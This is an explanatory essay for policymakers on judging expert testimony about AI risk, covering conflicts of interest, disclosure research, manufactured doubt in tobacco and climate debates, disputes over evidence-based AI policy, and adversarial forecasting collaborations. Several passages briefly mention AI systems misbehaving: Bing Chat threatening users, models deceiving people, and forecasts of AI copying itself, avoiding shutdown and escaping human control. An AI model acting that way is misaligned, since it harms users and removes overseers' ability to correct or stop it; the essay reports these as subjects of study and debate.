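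Another expert works for the developer. He would say "safe" with probability 0.95 if the system is safe and 0.7 if it is not. When he says "safe", the official's belief that the system is safe should rise from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.7), or 58%. The official can do the same calculation for "unsafe", using the probability that each expert does not say "safe".

| Expert and statement | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the statement |
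|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, "safe" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Conflicted, "safe" | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Independent, "unsafe" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Conflicted, "unsafe" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |

The conflicted expert's reassurance moves the official about a third as far as the independent expert's, but still towards safety, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of danger. It becomes worthless only if he would be equally likely to say "safe" whether or not it was true. Guerrero describes this case when he says that a listener should entirely discount a person who makes a claim only because he is paid to, on behalf of someone who wants it believed whether or not it is true.

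These figures assume the two experts have much the same information, but an employee may have seen test results that no outsider has. If those results led him to say "safe" with probability 0.98 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, his reassurance would raise an official's belief to 71%, almost as high as the independent expert's would. An expert's stake can therefore reduce the value of his advice less than a lack of information would.

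Nobody can supply the real probabilities for Amodei or LeCun, and an official who estimated them to two decimal places would be claiming precision she doesn't have. The exercise is still useful because it makes her compare how likely an expert would be to make a claim if it were true with how likely he would be to make it if it were false. People who dismiss an interested expert usually consider only the second probability.

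### Statements against interest

The conflicted expert's warning is the strongest evidence in the table. He so rarely calls a safe system unsafe that his warning means more than his independent colleague's. Courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements that were so damaging to the speaker's own interests that he would probably not have made them unless he believed them. For the same reason, the one unfavourable report in Friedberg's sample that was sponsored by a drug company deserves extra attention.

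Such warnings are rare because they go against the expert's interest. If safety and danger were equally likely, the conflicted expert would say "unsafe" less than 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the independent one. His warning also would not settle the matter for an official who starts with a firm opinion. If she initially put the chance of danger at 10%, his warning would raise her estimate to 40%.

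In AI, the harder task is deciding which statements are against interest, since a company may gain from alarm as well as from reassurance. Suppose the expert's stake favours alarm, so he says "unsafe" with probability 0.95 when that is true and 0.7 when it is false. The same warning then raises belief in danger to 58% rather than 86%. An official who thinks the expert's stake is equally likely to point either way should average the two sets of probabilities, which gives about 63%, compared with 78% after an independent expert's warning. She will therefore give an AI company's warnings too much weight if she treats them all as statements against interest.

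A company makes an admission against its own interest when it reports that its model is both less capable and less reliable at refusing dangerous requests than it had advertised, because the news helps neither its sales nor its case for light rules. A safety group does the same when it says that a danger it raised money to prevent has turned out to be small. An official can also look at what the speaker is asking for. A warning paired with a request for public money differs from one paired with a request for rules that would delay the speaker's own product.

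### Giving something up in order to speak

Some experts leave a job or risk losing money so that they can speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it, and he kept the shares.

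Acts like these are good evidence of sincerity, because someone who did not believe in the danger would have little reason to make such a sacrifice. Kokotajlo's refusal is the stronger evidence, because Hinton was 75 and already wealthy, so he had less to lose by leaving a salaried job. Neither act shows that the man was right, because neither is evidence of how reliable his judgement is.

People with opposite beliefs can both make sacrifices for them. LeCun gave up a senior post at Meta to start a company on the bet that current language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He is presumably as sincere about AI as Hinton is, but they cannot both be right about the danger.

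Resignations are also a biased sample of expert opinion. If a company has thousands of employees with a wide range of views, a few will be alarmed enough to leave even if the danger is small. Those who stay may be unworried, need the money, or think they can do more good from inside. A person who leaves publicly also acquires a new stake, since his reputation now depends on the warning. An official learns more from a resignation if the person brings evidence that others can check.

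### What disclosure does to advisers and listeners

If experts must declare their stakes, listeners can in principle apply the discount themselves. This helps only if listeners discount enough and experts don't change their advice in response. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both conditions with jars of coins.

In one experiment, participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers who could study the jar properly sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid for accuracy, about $20 when they were paid for a high guess without the guesser knowing,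 and about $24 when the guesser knew. Guessers who knew allowed for only some of the extra exaggeration, so disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered those of the guessers it was supposed to protect.

In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse. An adviser may exaggerate to make up for the discount he expects. He may also feel free to say what he likes because he has given fair warning.

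In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The burden of disclosure*, 2013) found that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet make them feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing meant denying the adviser something he had just said he wanted. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. So a legislator would do better to learn about a witness's interests from her staff than from the witness, and to decide after he has left.

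Other experiments found more favorable results for disclosure. *Nothing to Declare*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. It found that the prospect of disclosure led them to avoid one. An academic can do this by turning down a consulting fee, but the head of an AI company can't, because the conflict comes with the job.

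Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. Doctors have a strong norm of putting patients first. A company executive at a hearing owes his main duty to shareholders, so disclosure may not restrain him in the same way.

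Competition may also help keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar set-up with advisers who had to think about their reputations, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because although experts compete for officials' attention, an official who takes bad advice about a distant risk may not find out for years.

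Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable experiments are a good guide to real advice. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most biased experts believe what they say. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he helped to run the original coin-jar experiment, but the objection is fair.

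Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on laws that make drug companies report their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, had little effect on average payments, and companies responded by paying more money to fewer doctors.

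Researchers seem to take some notice when their colleagues disclose a conflict. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that when a medical journal's policy change made an author reveal a conflict, other researchers cited an earlier article by that author less often. Peer reviewers may take less notice. In an experimental study that Loewenstein co-wrote, most reviewers did not change their assessment of a paper after they saw its authors' conflicts, according to Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*.

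Barrios and colleagues measured how much readers say they discount a paper with a conflict of interest. They showed economists and members of the US public a study's main finding, asked how much they believed it, and then revealed the conflict. Trust fell by 28% on average. After allowing for readers who had already suspected a conflict, the team estimated that a conflicted paper had 39% less power to change a reader's mind than an otherwise identical one.

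The amount of money mattered little. A payment of $1 million reduced trust by 44%, and one of $10,000 reduced it by 37%. Control over the data mattered more. If a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52%, but if it waived that right, trust rose by 12%. These figures measure opinions about bias rather than bias itself, though they fit what Sismondo says about control in drug trials. The economists were not entirely even-handed. Specialists in competition policy were more forgiving than financial economists when the conflicted author was an expert witness in a competition case, and less forgiving when he was a financial consultant.

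### How much experts disclose

Readers can discount only the conflicts they know about. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or collaboration. They counted only ties within the period the journal's own rules cover, which is three to five years.

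They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a link to the industry in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The true share is probably higher, because the public records are incomplete. When the team checked them against editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They also omit shares and most consulting work, which are among the largest stakes in AI.

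Editors with recent ties to the companies also handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers mentioned the ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. That figure is less secure than the others because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named and may not be typical.

A weak connection is enough to count as a disclosable tie. An author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee would have one, even if Microsoft had no interest in her next study. The team found that papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The companies may have steered scientists towards the first subject or supported scientists who already preferred it. The team did not test whether authors with ties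 reached more favourable conclusions. Policy documents also cited papers with ties more often, so officials who rely on prominent research will see many of them.

The team wants stricter disclosure, so it has a position to defend. It also lists its own links, including a $50,000 Meta grant on which one member was senior personnel, though he received no money from it.

### What witnesses must tell Congress

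US congressional committees ask much less of their witnesses than these journals ask of authors. Under House of Representatives rules, witnesses who do not speak for a government must submit a CV and a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure form. They must list any federal grants and contracts related to the hearing, and any payments from foreign governments, that they or the organisations they represent received in the past three years. They must also say whether they are directors, officers, advisers or similar representatives of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee publishes the forms, if possible a day before the witnesses appear.

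The form doesn't cover shares, company grants, private consulting fees or donations from foundations. A professor who testifies about AI safety must report a related grant from the National Science Foundation but can leave out one from Google. An Anthropic executive must say that he is an officer of the company. An engineer there who holds no such position and speaks for herself can own $44 million of its shares without reporting them. A safety group doesn't have to name the donor who pays most of its salaries. The Senate's standing rules call for a written statement from witnesses in advance but don't require financial disclosure, although individual committees can ask for more.

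Members can fill some of these gaps by asking a witness what he owns and when he can sell it, who paid for the research he cites, and whether a company could have changed it or stopped its publication.

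## How doubt is manufactured, and how to tell it from real disagreement

Manufactured doubt is deliberate, unlike the funding effect, which can distort research without anyone meaning to deceive. A party that gains from delay exaggerates the uncertainty about a question or creates more. To a legislator, this can sound much like honest doubt, since honest scientists also say that the evidence is incomplete and that more research would help. The tobacco industry is the best case to study because lawsuits made its private papers public, so people can compare what the companies said with what they knew.

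### The tobacco companies' "open question"

By 1953, *Reader's Digest* had run an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and doctors at Sloan-Kettering had found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of the main US tobacco companies met that December with a public relations firm and decided to answer the science with research of their own, as *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts. Although they were rivals, they agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as safer than the others', according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009).

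On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. They said that experiments on mice were not regarded as conclusive, that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the cigarette industry.

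An official who read this in 1954 could have taken it for ordinary scientific caution, because the research was young. But a trial court later found that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. The Department of Justice quoted this finding in its Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. The government was a party to the case, but the companies did not challenge the court's factual findings on appeal. They kept calling the matter an open question for more than forty years, while their own research produced increasingly strong evidence that smoking caused disease.

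The tobacco companies set up the research body they had promised as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the rest. Company executives sat on its board, and it paid for special projects meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. Company lawyers directed some of this research. The industry then cited the findings as if they came from disinterested scientists.

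The most famous phrase in the industry's papers, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for cigarette advertisements with added text about health. Its author, probably a marketing manager, thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The phrase is weaker evidence of lying than it sounds. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a wiki page on the document, also quotes the author's hope that a controversy would let the company "put across the real facts", and a related paper called the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". Some of the marketing staff may have believed that. The finding of fraud rested on the conduct of senior executives and heads of research, who could be expected to know their companies' results and publicly contradicted those results.

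Fred Panzer worked for the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for the tobacco industry. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces in part, he told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A campaign like that is hard to expose because each statement in it may be defensible on its own.

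### Climate, and a catalogue of tactics

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the same methods through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. One of the main groups in the climate dispute was the Marshall Institute, a think tank of physicists who had made their careers in the Cold War. It gave the US government a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures and left out the graphs that suggested otherwise. According to *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021), members of the cabinet praised the report. The institute took money from bodies linked to fossil fuel companies, but Goldberg and Vandenberg also describe its physicists as eager to stay close to government, a second stake that an official would have missed by looking only at payments.

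Goldberg and Vandenberg compared these physicists and their associates with the tobacco, coal and sugar industries and with Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine. They found 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and tried to influence government. Goldberg and Vandenberg consider this combination the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured.

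Their method cannot establish that, because they studied only cases they already believed to be deceptive. A tactic is good evidence of deception only if honest parties use it much less often. Scientists criticise one another's study designs all the time, and almost every group that visits Congress wants to influence the law and brings eminent supporters. If 95% of doubt manufacturers criticise study designs and 80% of honest critics do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and an official who sees such criticism learns almost nothing about whether it is honest. Suppressing one's own unfavourable results is stronger evidence of deception, because honest people do it less often.

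Goldberg and Vandenberg accept part of this objection. They say some of the 28 tactics have legitimate uses, and that hiding information is stronger evidence than hosting a one-sided conference. They also say their cases would have been hard to build without documents released in lawsuits, which an official in the middle of a dispute seldom has.

### How to mislead people with honest studies

A propagandist does not need false or badly designed studies. Weatherall and colleagues showed this with a computer model in which scientists choose between two treatments. The established treatment works 50% of the time. The new one is slightly better, but nobody knows this at the start. Scientists who favour the new treatment try it on some patients, share the results with colleagues, and revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

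The policymakers in the model run no studies. They start out doubting the new treatment, hear results from some of the scientists, and revise their beliefs by the same rule the scientists use. A propagandist who wants them to prefer the old treatment sees all the scientists' results and passes on genuine ones, but only those in which the new treatment did badly. Under many conditions, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth, that the new treatment is better, while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

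Chance makes this possible. Suppose the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time. In about 26% of studies with ten patients, fewer than half the patients will get better. The figure falls to 13% for studies with 100 patients and to under 0.1% for studies with 1,000. If scientists test 1,000 patients in 100 studies of ten, the propagandist will have about 26 discouraging studies to hand out, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly give him none.

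He does not need all 26 studies. Suppose an official knows that the new treatment works either 55% or 45% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. She hears of a study in which four patients out of ten got better. This result is about 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 45% as if it is 55%, so her belief that the new treatment is better should fall from 50% to 40%. Five such studies would lower it to 12%. If she had seen that about 550 of all 1,000 patients got better, she would have been almost certain that the new treatment was better.

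Policymakers in the model do better when they listen to more scientists, when the treatments differ more, and when the studies are larger. But if each policymaker listens to a fixed number of scientists, adding more scientists often makes things worse, because they produce more misleading results for the propagandist to pick from. A long scientific debate can have the same effect, although it often helps the scientists themselves by keeping them from settling too early on the wrong answer.

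A propagandist can also run his own studies and publish only the convenient ones. In the most extreme version, he tests 1,000 patients one at a time, calls each test a study, and reports only the 450 or so failures. Journalists can have a similar but milder effect without meaning to. In the model, policymakers took longer to accept the better treatment when a journalist always reported one result for each side.

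The official in the worked example mistakenly treats five selected studies as a fair sample, as do the policymakers in the model. If she knew how the propagandist chose his studies, she would expect him to find some failures whichever treatment was better, and she would ask how many studies had been done in total. The model therefore probably overstates how easy it is to fool a wary official. It also lets policymakers count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist was less effective, but the overall pattern was similar.

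Much of the evidence about AI consists of single incidents, short tests and anecdotes, so it is easy to pick only the cases that support one side. A company can collect hundreds of cases in which a model behaved well, and a safety group can collect every case in which one deceived somebody. Selecting evidence can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. In the same example, about one in ten of the ten-patient studies would show at least eight successes, and an enthusiast could cite those to present a slightly better treatment as a breakthrough.

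### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy have led to a comparison with tobacco. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The same year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by 17 researchers, argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it.

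Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the existing evidence and can choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other harms are hard to measure or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and a record like that can lull engineers into ignoring warnings.

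Casper and colleagues also asked readers to guess the source of three unlabelled quotations. They came from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter. The quotations do sound alike, but people asking for more evidence sound the same whether little exists or plenty does. The doctor's words look bad today because of what researchers already knew about smoking in 1965.

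Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not say which. The omission was a real fault in an article written to influence policy, although "conveniently hidden" is a strong phrase for jobs that outsiders could look up. Casper and colleagues listed no such ties for the other 12 authors, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who wanted Congress to tackle the harm AI already does and so is unlikely to have joined a campaign for delay.

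Officials have to judge the case for high standards on its merits. A burdensome rule against an imaginary danger does harm, and governments can find it hard to withdraw a rule once they have built an agency around it. Arvind Narayanan, another of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot makes nobody much safer. Casado's firm is a major donor to Leading the Future, but officials should want to know the marginal risk no matter who raises the question.

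Casper and colleagues agree with part of this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since those produce evidence. Their 15 policy goals include registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

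One objection is that process rules could be a first step towards much heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They are less convincing on cost, because they call the risk that registration would burden some companies unnecessarily "practically negligible" without measuring it. They also have a stake, because all three have published research on auditing AI systems and several of their proposals would increase the demand for audits.

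The two groups are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests. The 17 authors had themselves called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that they did not give regulators a definite role in them. In 2025 many of the same authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*, arguing that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. People who only wanted to delay regulation would have little reason to ask for that.

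### The charge of manufactured alarm

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the opposite accusation. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

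The strategy Sacks described could work because, as Raji said in arguing against licences, large companies can cope with strict rules more easily than small ones. Many of the tactics Goldberg and Vandenberg catalogue would also suit this strategy, since a company can spread alarm by recruiting eminent supporters, appealing to emotion or posing as the public's defender. Anthropic's gifts to the Public First network could serve the same purpose.

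Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei then published a statement saying that the company was committed to American leadership in AI and supported AI start-ups (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). He also aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

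These replies are weak evidence, because a company trying to hold back start-ups would also say it supported them. The rules Anthropic asks for are better evidence. Clark's early opposition to licences counts against Sacks's theory, as does the company's wish to exempt small developers from transparency rules. Its later support for letting governments block dangerous models fits the theory better, since a well-funded company might find it easier to get a model approved.

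Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving government. On the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", according to Fortune (2026). This is hearsay, and even if Amodei said it and meant it, it would only partly support Sacks. It would suggest that Amodei wants his company to dominate, but also that he believes AI will be extraordinarily powerful, in which case his fear of it is probably sincere.

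### Tests that apply to both charges

Officials cannot observe anyone's intentions, but they can look for conduct that would be strange in someone who believed what they were saying. The most revealing test is to compare private statements with public ones, which exposed the tobacco companies. An AI company would fail this test if it told Congress that a model was safe after its own testers had reported that it was not. A company that warned of catastrophe would also fail if its executives privately treated the danger as a sales pitch. Without internal documents showing such a contradiction, accusing a company of hiding or exaggerating danger is a guess about its motives.

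Congress can demand documents and protect employees who come forward, but it should not treat a lack of damaging documents as strong evidence that a company did nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning companies that documents such as an engineer's email about a design fault can hurt them in court. A company that heeds this warning may have nothing incriminating to hand over.

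An official can also ask each party to say in advance what evidence would change its mind. The tobacco companies kept asking for more research for four decades, however much was done. The AI article did propose milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, but Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when these had been reached. A sceptic would do better to name a specific result, such as untrained people getting much further towards making a nerve agent with a chatbot than with a search engine. People who raise the alarm should answer the same question. A company that says future models may escape human control should be able to name a test result that would reassure it.

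Anyone who says the evidence is too thin should be willing to help gather more. Paying for research is not enough, since the tobacco companies did that. Officials need to know whether independent researchers control the work and are free to publish it. A company may have honest objections to a particular reporting rule, such as its cost or the exposure of trade secrets, but it should then suggest another way for outsiders to get the information. A company that warns of danger should publish its reassuring test results along with the frightening ones, and accept rules that are as strict for it as for its rivals.

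The last test, one of Guerrero's signs of dishonesty, is whether someone keeps repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Tobacco companies kept denying that smoking was harmful and attacked the Surgeon General's reports on it. Neither Sacks nor Anthropic clearly fails this test. Both have repeated their claims, but Anthropic has denied Sacks's charge without disproving it, and nobody has disproved Anthropic's warnings.

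A party may fail one of these tests through carelessness, or because the question is hard. Several failures together, especially if they include a gap between private and public statements, are good evidence of dishonesty. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, since a company can exaggerate a real danger.

### Where the tobacco comparison fails

Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as the misrepresentation of "knowable facts". The effect of smoking was knowable in the 1950s because researchers could count cases of lung cancer among smokers and non-smokers, and tobacco companies could learn the answer before the public did. A forecast that AI will escape human control concerns systems that nobody has built, so no company can be hiding test results from them. People can therefore doubt or believe the forecast without hiding anything.

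Casper and colleagues take a partial answer from Oreskes and Conway. Early research on the ozone layer and global warming also predicted damage before anyone had detected it, partly to prompt action in time. A forecast can therefore justify acting before the harm occurs. But those scientists could build on well-tested physics and chemistry. AI forecasters can measure how quickly today's systems are improving, but they have no comparable theory connecting those measurements to a catastrophe.

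AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies. Tobacco executives insisted on a united front, and Liggett was the only manufacturer in the government's case to break away, by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. AI companies contradict one another in public, and some of their leaders say their own products could become catastrophic.

The comparison with tobacco works better for AI systems that already exist. A developer that has tested a model knows things about it that officials do not, and could conceal them as the tobacco companies concealed their research. So when a witness tells a committee there is little evidence of danger from AI, its members should ask whether he means present models or future ones. If he means present ones, they can ask to see all the tests, including any he left out.

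## What debate, agreement and credentials show

An official may still face two experts who disagree after she has allowed for their stakes and found no sign of bad faith. Three more sources of evidence on Goldman's list can help her: how the experts argue, how many colleagues agree with each, and what qualifications they hold.

### Judging a debate

Goldman thinks a legislator who can't check experts' claims can still learn something from how they argue. Suppose a company scientist and a professor disagree about whether a chatbot helps people make weapons. The professor has an apparent rebuttal to all the scientist's evidence, but the scientist never manages to answer her rebuttals. Goldman calls the professor's advantage "dialectical superiority". The best explanation for it may be that she knows more, which would make her more likely to be right.

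The pattern has other possible explanations, such as practice or an easier side to defend. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers are an especially doubtful sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a witness's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for a convincing manner. An AI company can afford to rehearse its executives before a hearing, but few academics get the same help.

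Written exchanges would remove some of this advantage. A committee's staff could send each witness's main evidence to the other witness for a reply and note which points went unanswered. But a reply only has to convince a novice that the point was answered, and tobacco companies produced such replies for forty years.

Much of the public argument about AI contains no replies for an official to compare. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the factions in the AI debate, complained that these factions sometimes answer each other in letters and opinion pieces but more often promote their own views without acknowledging any alternative.

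### Learning from interested parties

Courts expect opposing sides, between them, to bring out the facts, even though each wants to win. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out mathematically when this should succeed. In its model, the parties can withhold facts but can't fake them, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose.

A sceptical listener may not need a debate. Suppose developers test their models for safety on a scale from 0 to 100, and each can either publish its true score or stay silent. If the regulator assumed that silent developers had average scores, those with high scores would publish to stand out. The average among the silent developers would then be lower, which would give the best of them a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. A regulator who understands this can treat silence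 as a bad result, provided she knows that the developer ran the test and which result it would prefer.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties generally isn't enough to help a listener who lacks this knowledge. If two companies both benefit from hiding a fact, hearing from both won't reveal it. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener can be much less sophisticated, because a fact that hurts one party helps the other, who will disclose it.

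AI company leaders and people who warn of catastrophe may both gain if senators believe that AI is extremely powerful, even though the two groups look like natural opponents. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points out that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to transforming society, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share that view. A senator who heard only from these two groups might never learn that a model had done badly outside the laboratory. She would also need to hear from a witness who gains from showing AI's limits, such as LeCun, whose company is a bet against current language models.

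The same two groups are more useful opponents on whether a company's safety measures work, because the campaigner gains if the measures fail and the company loses. Rival companies also have opposing interests here. OpenAI, for example, would benefit from exposing a fault in Anthropic's model and has the skill to look for one.

Even then, the opponent has to know the fact to disclose it. Campaigners can't disclose the results of a company's private tests, and nobody can yet verify a forecast about systems that don't exist. A government could help by requiring developers to list every safety test they run, even if they may keep some results private. Officials would then know when a company was withholding results and could ask why.

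### Opponents who try to find out why they disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the rest.

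The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video call. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

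The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, such as through a major fall in population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

The two groups disagreed mainly about speed and about how hard it would be to wipe out humanity. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and over how well society would respond. The underlying difference was in their starting points. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the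 concerned group thought that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. But officials can learn from it what evidence would worry the sceptics, who cared much more about demonstrations than theory.

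The project doesn't show how most experts respond to debate, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and AI has improved greatly since. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from an earlier and larger exercise. Four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters hardly moved either side, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. Scientists in other fields don't easily change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

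### Agreement between opponents

People who disagree about the future can still agree about what governments should do. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. The same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. Members of both teams then spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

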